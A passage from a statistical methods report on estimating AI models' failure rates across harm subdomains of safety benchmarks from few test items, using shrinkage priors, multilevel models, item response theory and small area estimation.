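| Failures out of 10 | Probability of an outlier | Estimate with the Beta prior | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
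| 4 | 8% | 22% | 24% |
| 6 | 46% | 28% | 42% |
| 8 | 95% | 34% | 73% |

The mixture nearly stops shrinking at 8 failures, but it has little effect on the result we have. The 5% is also a judgment, since twelve subdomains are too few to show how common outliers are. Raising it to 20% would increase the estimate for 4 failures to 28%.

Hull and Kolesár describe a similar mixture for studies of biased judges, in which some share of judges have no bias. The mixture shrinks small estimates nearly to zero and large ones much less. They warn that very flexible priors need many units and trustworthy assumptions about the noise, which would rule out such priors for a benchmark with a dozen subdomains.

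### Separate groups for severe harms

An evaluator who doubts that severe and mild harms are exchangeable can shrink their failure rates toward separate averages. In the MLCommons results, the three severe hazards listed above average about 3.5%. Shrinking toward that rate, with *M* still at 24.4, gives an estimated failure rate of 2.5% for 0 failures out of 10, instead of 11%.

On its own, though, this makes the original objection worse. The estimate for a severe subdomain with 4 failures out of 10 would shrink to 14%, compared with 22% under a common mean, because the evaluator has assumed that severe harms are rare.

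Adding the mixture prior within the severe group solves this. When ordinary subdomains fail about 3.5% of the time, 4 failures in 10 items raise the probability that a subdomain is an outlier from 5% to 62%, and its estimated failure rate becomes 31%. Separate groups and a heavy-tailed prior therefore work much better together than either does alone. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results, because moving a subdomain afterwards could produce almost any estimate. Small groups also make *M* harder to estimate, so the evaluator may have to use the value estimated from the full benchmark, as this calculation does.

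### When underestimating is worse

The posterior mean minimizes squared error, which counts an estimate 10 points too low the same as one 10 points too high. In many safety decisions, those errors aren't equally bad. Suppose missing a subdomain with a true failure rate above 30% is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Under Hull and Kolesár's rule for unequal losses, the evaluator would then flag any subdomain with more than a 10% probability of a true rate above 30%. With the example's original Beta prior, that probability is about 14% after 4 failures and 7% after 3, so the evaluator would flag only the worst subdomain, even though its estimated rate is 22%.

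If the evaluator must publish a single number, and each point of underestimation is nine times as bad as a point of overestimation, the best choice is the 90th percentile of the posterior. That percentile is 32% after 4 failures and 18% after none. Using it raises the estimates for safe subdomains too, so readers need to know that the number is deliberately cautious. The percentile also depends on the upper tail of the posterior, which the plug-in method makes too thin.

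Even when errors matter more in some subdomains than in others, the evaluator is minimizing an average over subdomains. Hull and Kolesár point out that the case for shrinkage disappears if the goal is to minimize the worst error in any single subdomain. They also don't recommend it for someone who wants to know about one particular subdomain. A regulator who asked about biological weapons before the test began has no reason to accept more error there in exchange for better estimates of fraud and hate speech. The raw rate with its wide interval is the better answer for that regulator, and writing more items on biological weapons would improve it.

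## Multilevel models of items, subdomains and models

The shrinkage methods above pull each subdomain's estimate toward one average, or toward the average of a group the evaluator picked by hand. A *multilevel model* shrinks at several levels at once. It separates how much AI models differ overall, how much kinds of harm differ, and how far an AI model's failure rate on one kind of harm departs from what those two differences predict. It estimates from the data how strongly to shrink each part.

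### The equation and its terms

Let *p* be the chance that model *m* fails on item *i*, which belongs to subdomain *s* of domain *d*. A standard multilevel logistic model is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = μ + model_m + domain_d + subdomain_s + (model × subdomain)_ms + item_i.

The left side is the log-odds of failure, or logit. It can take any value, so the terms on the right can sum to any number without pushing *p* below 0% or above 100%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 15% failure rate to 32%, but a 2% rate only to 5%.

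The constant μ sets the overall level. The model, subdomain, interaction and item terms mean the same as in the generalizability formula, but on the log-odds scale, where a positive value means more failures. The domain term represents how difficult a broad type of harm is for all models. Only the interaction term lets one model have a weakness the others don't share. Each of these terms has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and its own standard deviation (σ_model, σ_domain and so on), which the evaluator estimates together with μ and the terms themselves.

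A subdomain's true failure rate is an average over items, so leaving out the item term and converting the rest to a percentage gives the wrong rate. Suppose the typical prompt in a subdomain fails 5% of the time and σ_item is 2. The average over all prompts is then about 13%, because the hardest prompts fail much more often than 5%, while the easiest can't go below zero. Reporting 5% would understate the true rate by more than half.

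Estimating all the terms requires several models' answers to the same items. The equation reduces to μ + subdomain_s when there is one model, one run per item and no grouping into domains, as in the twelve-subdomain example.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

*No pooling* estimates each subdomain from its own items alone, which is equivalent to an infinite σ_subdomain. *Complete pooling* sets σ_subdomain to zero and gives every subdomain the overall rate. *Partial pooling* estimates σ_subdomain and gives each subdomain a rate between those two estimates. The table compares them for an overall rate of 15% and a σ_subdomain of 0.5, which is a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points between subdomains.

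| Failures | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 15% | 12% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 15% | 7% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 15% | 21% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 15% | 32% |

The model needs no special rule for unequal item counts. Each response contributes one factor to the likelihood, so a subdomain's estimate depends less on the rest of the benchmark when the subdomain has fifty responses than when it has ten.

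Ordinary logistic regression works poorly for subdomains with no failures. If each subdomain has its own free coefficient and all ten responses in a subdomain are safe, the best-fitting value is minus infinity, and software typically reports a large negative number with a very large standard error. The multilevel model prevents this because its normal distribution of subdomain terms makes extreme values improbable.

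With several models in the data, a subdomain's estimate moves toward the rate that the other models' results suggest for that subdomain, rather than toward the overall rate. If most models fail on about 40% of credit requests, then 4 failures out of 10 from a new, otherwise average model will leave its estimate near 40%. This is a big improvement when a subdomain is hard for all the models. It also helps with very safe models, since the results of a model that never fails can't show on their own which subdomains are difficult. However, the estimates for a model trained in an unusual way are too close to those of other models, especially if σ for the interaction is small.

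### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package for fitting such models to AI evaluations. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of sets of parameter values in proportion to how well they fit the data and the priors. Evaluators can calculate estimates and intervals for every level directly from these draws. The paper's three examples measure ability, so their results are success rates.

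The first example covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The multilevel model estimated its success rate at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Pooling all the answers would give an overall score of about 78%, because there are five times as many reasoning questions. The multilevel model's overall estimate lies midway between the two domains. Averaging the two domain scores would also stop the larger domain from dominating. Luettgau and colleagues accept this but argue that the simple average lacks a reliable standard error. Their argument is reasonable, but two domains provide very little information about how much domains differ, so the width of the overall interval depends heavily on the prior.

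The second example compares the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding test (an interval of 47% to 53%, against 34% to 40%), and on BoolQ, a reading test (80% to 83%, against 75% to 78%). Ordinary t-tests found the same two differences. With samples this large, pooling hardly changes the estimates.

In this second model, each subdomain effect belongs to one domain of one language model, and there is no separate term for how hard a subdomain is for both language models. GPT-4o's results on BoolQ therefore don't directly inform the estimate for Claude on BoolQ. A safety evaluator who wants to tell whether a subdomain is hard for both language models or only for one has to add the crossed terms in the equation above.

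In the third example, four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task and setting. The models solved most tasks on every attempt or on none. A beta-binomial version, which lets success rates vary more between tasks, fitted these results better than a binomial one. The repeated-run experiments showed that harmful prompts often produce a similar pattern, so the beta-binomial version is worth testing there too.

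Luettgau and colleagues state that the method gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Shrinkage theory supports a version of this claim, but the paper contains no simulation that compares estimates from small samples with known true rates. Its closest example to such a small sample is GAIA, where each task has about ten attempts but the whole data set has 11,650 observations. Those ten attempts also repeat a single task, so they provide less information than ten independent items would.

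Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky with small samples because an interval based on few items can be wide enough to contain a narrower one even when the models differ. With uniform priors, 1 failure in 10 items gives an interval of about 1% to 37%, and 25 failures in 100 give about 17% to 34%. Under this rule, an evaluator would call these models equivalent, although the first might have a failure rate of 2%. To show equivalence, an evaluator should choose the largest acceptable difference and calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller.

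### Priors when there are few subdomains

A Bayesian multilevel model needs a prior for each standard deviation. A common choice is the half-normal, the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero. Its scale determines how large a standard deviation is plausible. In their second example, Luettgau and colleagues used a scale of 0.1 for the priors on the model, domain and subdomain standard deviations. They call such priors mildly informative. With hundreds or thousands of questions per subdomain, the data easily outweighed them.

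Ten items per subdomain would not. A prior scale of 0.1 gives a 95% probability that σ_subdomain is below 0.2, or about 2.5 percentage points when failure rates are near 15%. The table shows the resulting estimates for the twelve-subdomain example, with the overall rate held at 15%.

| Scale of the half-normal prior | Estimate for 0 failures out of 10 | Estimate for 4 failures out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
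| 0.1 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 19% |
| 1 | 11% | 22% |
| 2 | 11% | 23% |

Copying the scale of 0.1 would amount to complete pooling. The estimated failure rates would be nearly the same in all subdomains, and a reader might mistake this for a finding when it came from the prior. Above a scale of 1, the estimates change little as the scale increases.

The prior has this much influence because the counts contain little information about σ_subdomain. They are only about 1.2 times as probable with a σ_subdomain of 0.5 as with zero, and about 0.65 times as probable with 1, which would mean a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A benchmark that groups its subdomains into three or four domains has even less information about σ_domain. A flat prior on σ_domain doesn't solve this, because it leaves a lot of probability on absurdly large differences. It may be better to drop the domain level,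 or to take σ_domain from a larger benchmark with similar categories.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, which simulates data from the priors before looking at the results. If σ_subdomain is 0.1 and the overall rate is 15%, then 95% of subdomains should have true failure rates between about 13% and 18%. The MLCommons hazard rates quoted earlier differ by up to 2.8 in log-odds, far more than this, so a scale of about 1 is much easier to defend.

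### Checking the fitted model

After fitting the statistical model, an evaluator should first confirm that the sampling worked. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains of draws and check that they agree. The chains can agree even when the statistical model describes the data badly.

A *posterior predictive check* simulates new test results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. Useful quantities to compare for subdomain rates are the number of perfect scores, the highest failure count and the overall spread. In the twelve-subdomain example, this check has little power, because even equal true rates would produce similar counts, but it would still catch a gross mismatch. With a σ_subdomain of 0.5, fewer than 1% of simulated tests would contain a subdomain with 8 failures, so seeing one in the real results would mean the normal distribution's tails are too thin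 and a heavy-tailed prior is needed.

Held-out data provide a tougher test. The evaluator fits the multilevel model without some responses and scores the probabilities it gives them. What to hold out depends on how people will use the estimates. Leaving out single items tests predictions for more prompts in known subdomains, while leaving out all of one AI model's results in a subdomain tests how well the other AI models' results predict them. As with split halves, related prompts have to stay together. Leave-one-out cross-validation repeats the process for each observation, and the WAIC score in *HiBayES* approximates it without refitting.

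The evaluator can refit the model with the prior scale halved, with it doubled, and with a heavier-tailed distribution for the subdomains. If the estimate for a dangerous subdomain varies from 19% to 31% across these fits, the published result should include that range.

### Five laboratory tasks

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how pooling works with very few groups. The trial had 77 people in the language-model arm and 76 in the internet-only arm, and few of them succeeded on some of the five tasks, so the separate estimates for each task were imprecise. The ratio of success rates between the two arms ranged from 0.85 to 1.58 across tasks, and the 95% interval for the last task ran from 0.57 to 4.43.

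After seeing these results, the researchers fitted four Bayesian models, which differed in whether they pooled across tasks and whether they included a term for each participant's skill. The skill term plays a role like that of the term for each AI model in a safety benchmark. The researchers selected the version with both pooling and the skill term. It predicted a success ratio of 1.42 for a new task of the same kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

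Pooling reversed the direction of one result. Four people with language models and five without completed all three core tasks, a ratio of 0.79, whereas the pooled model estimated 1.32. Both intervals comfortably include 1, so the estimates don't contradict each other. The pooled estimate draws on the hundreds of attempts at single tasks. This is sensible when the effects are similar across tasks, but it would mislead if language models helped with some tasks and hindered others.

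The evidence for pooling across tasks was slight. Pooling improved the cross-validation score by only 1.8 points, compared with about 54 for adding participant skill. The total score had a standard error of about 16 (none is reported for the differences). The upper limit of 2.62 for a new task depends on how effects vary between tasks, which is hard to estimate from only five tasks. The tasks also aren't clearly exchangeable, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce a virus.

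All four models gave similar overall effects but differed on the individual tasks. A safety evaluator should expect the same pattern, where modelling choices change the subdomain estimates but barely affect the average.

### Learning item difficulty from other models

*Item response theory*, which exam boards developed to compare people who answered different questions, concentrates on the model and item terms. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that model *m* responds safely to item *i* as

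P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*_i(θ_m − *b*_i)]).

θ_m is the model's ability, which for a safety test means its tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards. The difficulty *b*_i is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination *a*_i measures how sharply the item separates models above that point from those below it. If *a*_i is 1 for every item, the formula reduces to a multilevel model with only model and item terms, apart from the reversed signs.

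On an item with *b* at 0 and *a* at 2, a model with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time and one with an ability of −1 passes 12%. On a second item with the same *b* but *a* at 0.5, they pass 62% and 38% of the time, so a single response is much weaker evidence of which model gave it. The item's information, *a*²P(1 − P), measures this. For a model with an ability of 0, the first item has 16 times as much information as the second. A third item with *a* at 2 but *b* at −3 is so easy that this model passes 99.8% of the time, so the item has about a hundredth of the first item's information.

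To use the formula, an evaluator first gives the whole benchmark to many models and estimates the item parameters from their answers. A new model can then take a short test. In adaptive testing, a program picks the most informative item at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate after each response, and repeats.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to analyse 192 models on eight benchmarks, which test the refusal of harmful requests, excessive refusal and truthfulness. They dropped 188 of the 5,255 items because they had gone unanswered or every model handled them the same way. They also needed priors to keep the estimates stable. When they analysed two halves of the models separately, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items from one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other without priors,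 compared with 68% with priors.

For the 134 models with complete scores, they then tested how many underlying abilities could account for the eight benchmark abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness raises scores on some benchmarks and lowers them on others, since models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to refuse more harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard. The effects of strictness therefore partly cancel out in a plain average of these scores.

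Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard at least two factors as well established and the third as less certain. Another reason for caution about contextual harm is that the two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two that grade responses by searching for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the grading method.

### How short can a safety test be?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested shorter versions of the benchmarks on models they had left out of the calibration. About ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50 items, random selection did as well as or better than adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

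Two months earlier, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) had applied the same formula to six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models for each, in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They judged each short test by how closely its ranking of ten held-out models matched the full benchmark's ranking. The table gives the first test length they tried at which adaptive selection reached a rank correlation of 0.90. Adaptive selection never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench.

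| Benchmark | Total items | Items used | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Both studies found that a few dozen items can usually replace a much longer test, and that choosing items well matters most when the test is very short. Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive selection on HarmBench, which seems to conflict with the results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, but the latter measured errors in scores rather than rankings. Score errors can shrink without changing a ranking. Rankings are also easier to get right, because models that differ widely will fall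 into roughly the right order even if every score is several points off. Score error is more relevant for judging whether a failure rate is acceptable.

Neither result shows that ten items can replace a full test of each subdomain. Six AIR-Bench items can cover at most 6 of its 314 categories. They still recover the ranking because models that refuse more in one category generally refuse more in others.

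### A new weakness in one subdomain

Suppose a new model behaves like its predecessors on SORRY-Bench, except that it fails all ten items in one of the 44 categories, where earlier models were nearly always safe. Its overall score changes by only 10 in 440, or 2.3 percentage points. A short test that missed the problem would still predict that score well and would count as a success by the standard of both studies.

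The test is also likely to miss the problem, because ten items drawn at random from the 440 would include none from that category 79% of the time. Adaptive selection would probably do worse, because items that nearly every earlier model passed provide very little information about overall ability, and calibration removes any item that all of them passed. But a failure on such an item would reveal that the new model is different.

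A test with a single ability sets the model-by-subdomain variance in the multilevel equation to zero, so two models with the same θ must have the same expected failure rate in every subdomain, however they were trained. Using three abilities relaxes this constraint a little, but still can't describe a weakness that none of the calibration models had. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait and that item parameters describe a particular set of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that their short tests may not stay informative for future models.

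An evaluator can add the missing term by replacing θ_m with θ_m + δ_ms, where δ_ms is the model's departure from its usual ability in subdomain *s*. Estimating δ_ms requires responses from that model in that subdomain, so the evaluator again needs items there. Calibration still helps, because failing a prompt that 99% of models handle safely is much stronger evidence of a weakness than failing one that only half handle safely. A developer could run the short test on every training checkpoint and use the saved runs for longer tests of the subdomains where a hidden weakness would do the most harm.

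## Small area estimation with outside information

The US Census Bureau publishes yearly income and poverty figures for every county, although its surveys reach only a few households in many of them. It therefore uses *small area estimation*, which combines each area's small sample with outside information such as tax records. These figures helped allocate more than $14 billion of federal money in 2013 (Kawano, Parker and Li, 2026, *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*).

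A safety evaluator can treat subdomains like counties. The outside information might be earlier AI models' failure rates on the same kinds of request. The multilevel models above also used other AI models' results, but they needed the responses to each item. Small area methods can work from a table of published rates, and can also use anything else that helps predict which subdomains are difficult.

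### The Fay-Herriot model

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot introduced the standard method in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. It has two parts, which Das and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation*, call the sampling model and the linking model:

p̂_i = *p*_i + *e*_i,

*p*_i = β_0 + β_1*x*_i + *v*_i.

The sampling error *e*_i is the gap between subdomain *i*'s raw rate and its true failure rate, and its variance is *d*_i. The covariate *x*_i is outside information about the subdomain. The last term, *v*_i, is the part of the true rate that the covariate doesn't predict, and its variance is σ_v². Both *e*_i and *v*_i have normal distributions.

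Statisticians call the regression prediction, β_0 + β_1*x*_i, the synthetic estimate. It has little sampling noise because it uses data from every subdomain, but it misses whatever is peculiar to this one. The Fay-Herriot estimate gives a weight of *w* to the raw rate and 1 − *w* to the synthetic estimate. With known coefficients, its error is *we*_i − (1 − *w*)*v*_i, so its mean squared error is

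*w*²*d*_i + (1 − *w*)²σ_v².

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *wd*_i = (1 − *w*)σ_v², and therefore

*w* = σ_v² / (σ_v² + *d*_i).

With this weight, the mean squared error is *wd*_i. If the covariate is useless, β_1 is zero and the method shrinks each estimate toward a plain mean.

### The twelve subdomains with a covariate

Suppose we know how often earlier AI models failed in each subdomain of the twelve-subdomain example. The table's second column gives these invented rates. Regressing the raw rates on them gives a line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so each synthetic estimate equals the earlier models' failure rate.

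The squared distances from the line add up to 0.135. Dividing by 10 (twelve subdomains minus two coefficients) gives a variance of 0.0135. Sampling noise accounts for an average of 0.0124, which leaves 0.0011 for σ_v². The weight on the raw rate is 0.0011/0.0135, or about 0.08.

| Failures out of 10 | Earlier models' failure rates | Shrunk toward the plain mean | Fay-Herriot estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
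| 0 | 5%, 10%, 20% | 11% | 5%, 9%, 18% |
| 1 | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% | 14% | 5%, 10%, 15%, 19% |
| 2 | 10%, 25% | 16% | 11%, 25% |
| 3 | 15%, 20% | 19% | 16%, 21% |
| 4 | 25% | 22% | 26% |

The three subdomains with perfect scores now have very different estimated failure rates. One estimate is 18%, which is above the model's overall failure rate, because ten safe responses are too few to move the estimate far from a record of 20%.

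This is also the method's main danger. Suppose the same line and weight came from a benchmark with hundreds of subdomains, where one unusual result hardly affects the fit. If a new model failed 6 of 10 items in a subdomain where earlier models failed 5% of the time, its estimated failure rate there would be 9%. A covariate based on earlier models therefore works worst for a weakness that only the new model has. A heavy-tailed distribution for *v*_i would reduce the problem, as it does in ordinary shrinkage.

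### How large the remaining error is

For the subdomain with 4 failures, the formula *wd*_i gives a typical error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for the raw rate. The 3.2 figure is far too low because the formula assumes that we know the regression line and σ_v². Including the uncertainty in the line raises the typical error to 6.3 points, and also including the uncertainty in σ_v² raises it to about 7.9.

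Estimating this error from the data requires one more adjustment. Plugging in an estimated σ_v² makes *wd*_i too small on average, so the usual formula (Prasad and Rao, 1990) counts the last source of uncertainty twice. Here it gives an error of about 9.3 points, which removes most of the apparent gain in precision, though the formula is approximate and twelve subdomains is a small number for it.

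These errors are averages over many subdomains with the same covariate value. *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators* (Dong and Li, 2026) distinguishes this unconditional error from the conditional error, which holds the true rates fixed. If a subdomain's true failure rate is 20 points above its synthetic estimate, the combined estimate will be about 18 points too low on average.

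### Where the outside information can come from

Results from related models are the most obvious source of outside information. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task. They tried three covariates: a small general model's results, a mathematics model's results, and the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly. The last had a correlation of 0.61 with phi-4's results on individual questions, compared with 0.33 and 0.31 for the two single models.

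The two single models predicted individual answers almost equally well, but the general model was much more useful as a covariate. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages were misleading about which task types were hard. An evaluator should therefore judge a covariate by how well it predicts subdomain rates.

Results from other benchmarks can also supply a starting estimate. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a competition entry that predicts an AI system's results on a new benchmark. The entry uses public results to set the mean of a Beta prior, and gives that prior the same weight as two test items. After ten real items, the prior's weight is 2/12, so the estimate quickly moves away from a misleading prior.

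Fogliato and colleagues used text embeddings of the questions and the tested models' confidence in their answers as inputs. When they removed one group of inputs at a time, accuracy fell most without the confidence scores and the terms for each model, while removing the embeddings made little difference. Embeddings might help more on safety prompts if related harms have similar failure rates, but that needs testing.

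Automated judges are useful when human labels are scarce. Kawano, Li and Parker had GPT-5-nano predict users' satisfaction with chatbot responses in PRISM, a public collection of rated conversations. Its scores correlated 0.40 with individual ratings, but 0.93 when scores and ratings were averaged within 63 groups of responses. The judge has to score many more responses than people label. If it scores only the same ten responses that people labeled, an unusually easy set of prompts will lower both the raw failure rate and the covariate computed from the judge's scores, and the formula will treat the same chance error as two separate pieces of evidence.

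### What goes wrong with failure counts

The Fay-Herriot model treats each subdomain's sampling variance as known. If that variance is estimated from the subdomain's own raw failure rate, a subdomain with no failures gets an estimated variance of zero, so its estimated failure rate stays at 0%, as it does with ordinary shrinkage.

The other estimates are also distorted, because low raw rates have small estimated variances and so get the most weight in the fit. In the twelve-subdomain example without a covariate, and with a between-subdomain variance of 0.0050, the fitted average is 7.7%, about half the observed overall failure rate of 15%. The subdomain with 4 failures gets an estimate of 13%, which is also below the overall rate.

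A simple fix is to pool the variances. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) assumes that single responses have the same variance in every group, estimates that variance from all the data, and divides it by each group's sample size. The covariate calculation above also used a pooled variance. Pooling works reasonably well when failure rates are similar across subdomains, but it overstates the noise in very safe ones.

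The evaluator can instead calculate each variance from the synthetic estimate. With ten items, a predicted rate of 5% gives a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, and a rate of 25% gives 13.7. Survey statisticians do something similar with a generalized variance function, which smooths the estimated variances across areas. *Fully Bayesian Spectral Clustering and Benchmarking with Uncertainty Quantification* (Fúquene-Patiño, 2025) uses one to estimate household internet access in 294 Colombian municipalities.

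Even with the right variances, a normal distribution is a poor fit for rates near zero because it allows negative rates. Converting to log-odds prevents this, but the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. Adding a fraction of a failure and of a success to each subdomain avoids the infinite value, but the estimate then depends partly on an arbitrary choice of fraction. Adding half of each turns 0 failures out of 10 into 4.5%, while adding a tenth of each turns it into 1%.

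With ten items per subdomain, modeling the counts directly is better. A multilevel logistic model with a subdomain covariate does this and needs no separate estimate of the sampling variance. Dong and Li use a beta-binomial version for clustered survey responses. Their version would also suit benchmarks with several rewordings of each prompt. Das and Drechsler point to several successful uses of the Fay-Herriot model for yes-or-no outcomes, so it remains reasonable for larger samples, or when only the rates and sample sizes are available.

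### Tests on language models

Fogliato and colleagues tested a combined estimate of this kind in 2024, using shrinkage with boosted decision trees as the regression. They sampled each topic in proportion to its size, with at least ten questions from any topic that had 50 or more. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimate had about 20% less squared error than the regression alone, and it also beat the raw rates.

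They also gave every topic the same number of questions. The table shows the median squared error across data sets, relative to that of the raw rates.

| Questions per topic | Regression alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

Even with ten questions, regression alone was only slightly better than the raw rates. On the BIG-bench text-generation tasks, where the raw rates did best, the typical error was 3.2 points for the raw rates, 14.0 for the regression and 4.0 for the combination. The weighting used in the combination avoided most, but not all, of the extra error from the poor regression.

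The theoretical guarantee for the combined estimate's intervals covers only their average coverage across subdomains. If the intervals for 19 subdomains always contained the true rate and the interval for a twentieth never did, average coverage would still be 95%. Fogliato and colleagues warn against using these intervals to test individual groups.

*SureMap* estimates error rates for groups of people defined by race, sex and age. Its prior includes a shared effect, an effect for each attribute and an effect for each particular combination. A safety evaluator could use the same structure for types of harm crossed with languages or attack styles. To set the size of each effect, Khodak and colleagues use Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the total squared error without knowing the true values. For *k* subdomains with the same sampling variance *d*, it is

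Σ(estimate_i − p̂_i)² − *kd* + 2*d* Σ(∂estimate_i/∂p̂_i).

The derivative measures how much each estimate changes with its raw rate, so the last term penalizes methods that fit the noise in the raw rates. In the twelve-subdomain example, with shrinkage toward a fixed 15%, the estimated error is lowest when the raw rates have a weight of 0.22.

On two data sets of hospital and census records, SureMap was clearly more accurate than the competing methods, especially for small groups. On speech recognition it was about as good as a James-Stein method. A second version also uses results from other users of the same AI system. Khodak and colleagues tested it on an income classifier in 50 US states and territories, and it roughly halved the average error of the raw rates in a typical state. They caution that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are, which could make people overconfident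 about fairness.

### Newer methods that use a judge

Several later methods build on prediction-powered inference, the kind of judge-based correction in PPI++. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) combines this correction with shrinkage across problems. Kawano, Li and Parker use the corrected rates in a Fay-Herriot model and add effects for broader categories, so that the estimates for closely related subdomains influence each other most.

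They tested this on phi-4 by drawing 932 of 9,324 questions 100 times, with about 27 questions per task type in each draw. The raw rates had a typical error of 8.2 points. Shrinking them toward a plain mean barely helped. With all the additions, the error was 5.9 points using the best covariate and 7.2 using the worst. The intervals contained the true rates 93% to 95% of the time. Most of the gain generally came from the covariate, so an evaluator with no useful outside information should expect a much smaller improvement.

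Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, instead use other tasks to learn how the judge's scores relate to human labels, then correct the result with the target task's own labels. This method narrowed the intervals when labels were scarce in a study of whether language models changed their answers to election questions based on the user's stated background.

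The paper also proves that, in large samples, sharing can improve on PPI++ only if the relationship between scores and labels is curved. That improvement requires a judge that gives graded scores rather than pass or fail, because a straight line can fit any relationship with only two possible scores.

No published study appears to have tested small area estimation on AI models' failure rates in safety subdomains. Fogliato and colleagues included ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements, but measured how accurately models classified them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a single daily sample to estimate how common prohibited content is on a platform, broken down in many ways. This prevalence is closer to a safety failure rate, but it describes the platform's content rather than a model's responses.

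The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with *SafetyFlow*, which has about 88 prompts in each of 265 subcategories. A researcher could repeatedly draw ten prompts from each subcategory and compare each method's estimates with the failure rates on all 88. Until someone does this, the gains found in estimating accuracy are only a rough guide to the gains for safety, because most safety failure rates are much closer to zero and the samples are smaller.

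### Making the estimates match the total

The failure rate for a whole benchmark is usually much more precise than any subdomain's rate. Survey statisticians call adjusting small area estimates to add up to a trusted total *benchmarking*. Fúquene-Patiño, for example, adjusts municipal estimates to agree with figures for larger regions.

The faulty fit with separate variances gives twelve estimates that average 7.7%, although the AI model failed on 15% of the items. Multiplying each estimate by 15/7.7 corrects the average and raises the worst subdomain from 13% to 26%, but leaves three subdomains at 0%. Adding 7.3 points to each instead puts those three at 7.3% and the worst at about 21%. Both adjustments match the total, so it can't be used to choose between them. A large mismatch is a reason to fix the statistical model before adjusting its estimates.

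Estimates that match the total can still be wrong. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) notes that errors in different areas can cancel out in the total. If the statistical model is right, benchmarking also makes the estimates less accurate. Moving an estimate *b* points away from its posterior mean adds *b*² to its expected squared error, and the published interval should allow for this. With only 120 test items, the total itself has a standard error of about 3 points, so forcing an exact match makes little sense.

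### Reweighting to expected use

An evaluator can weight the subdomain rates by each subdomain's expected share of a product's requests, but this can make the overall score much noisier. If half of all requests fall in one of twelve subdomains and the rest are spread evenly, the weighted score from 120 items is about as precise as an unweighted score from 37. The evaluator would do better to test more items in the common subdomain.

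Weights can also correct the mix of prompts within a subdomain. Suppose a model fails 1 of 8 blunt requests and 1 of 2 disguised ones, for a raw rate of 20%. If real users make both kinds equally often, the reweighted rate is the average of 12.5% and 50%, or about 31%. The two disguised requests then carry half the weight in the estimate.

Polling companies have the same problem when their volunteers differ from the general population. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) reviews two main solutions. One gives more weight to the kinds of people the sample underrepresents. The other models how the outcome depends on people's characteristics, then predicts it for the whole population. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two and need only one of them to be right.

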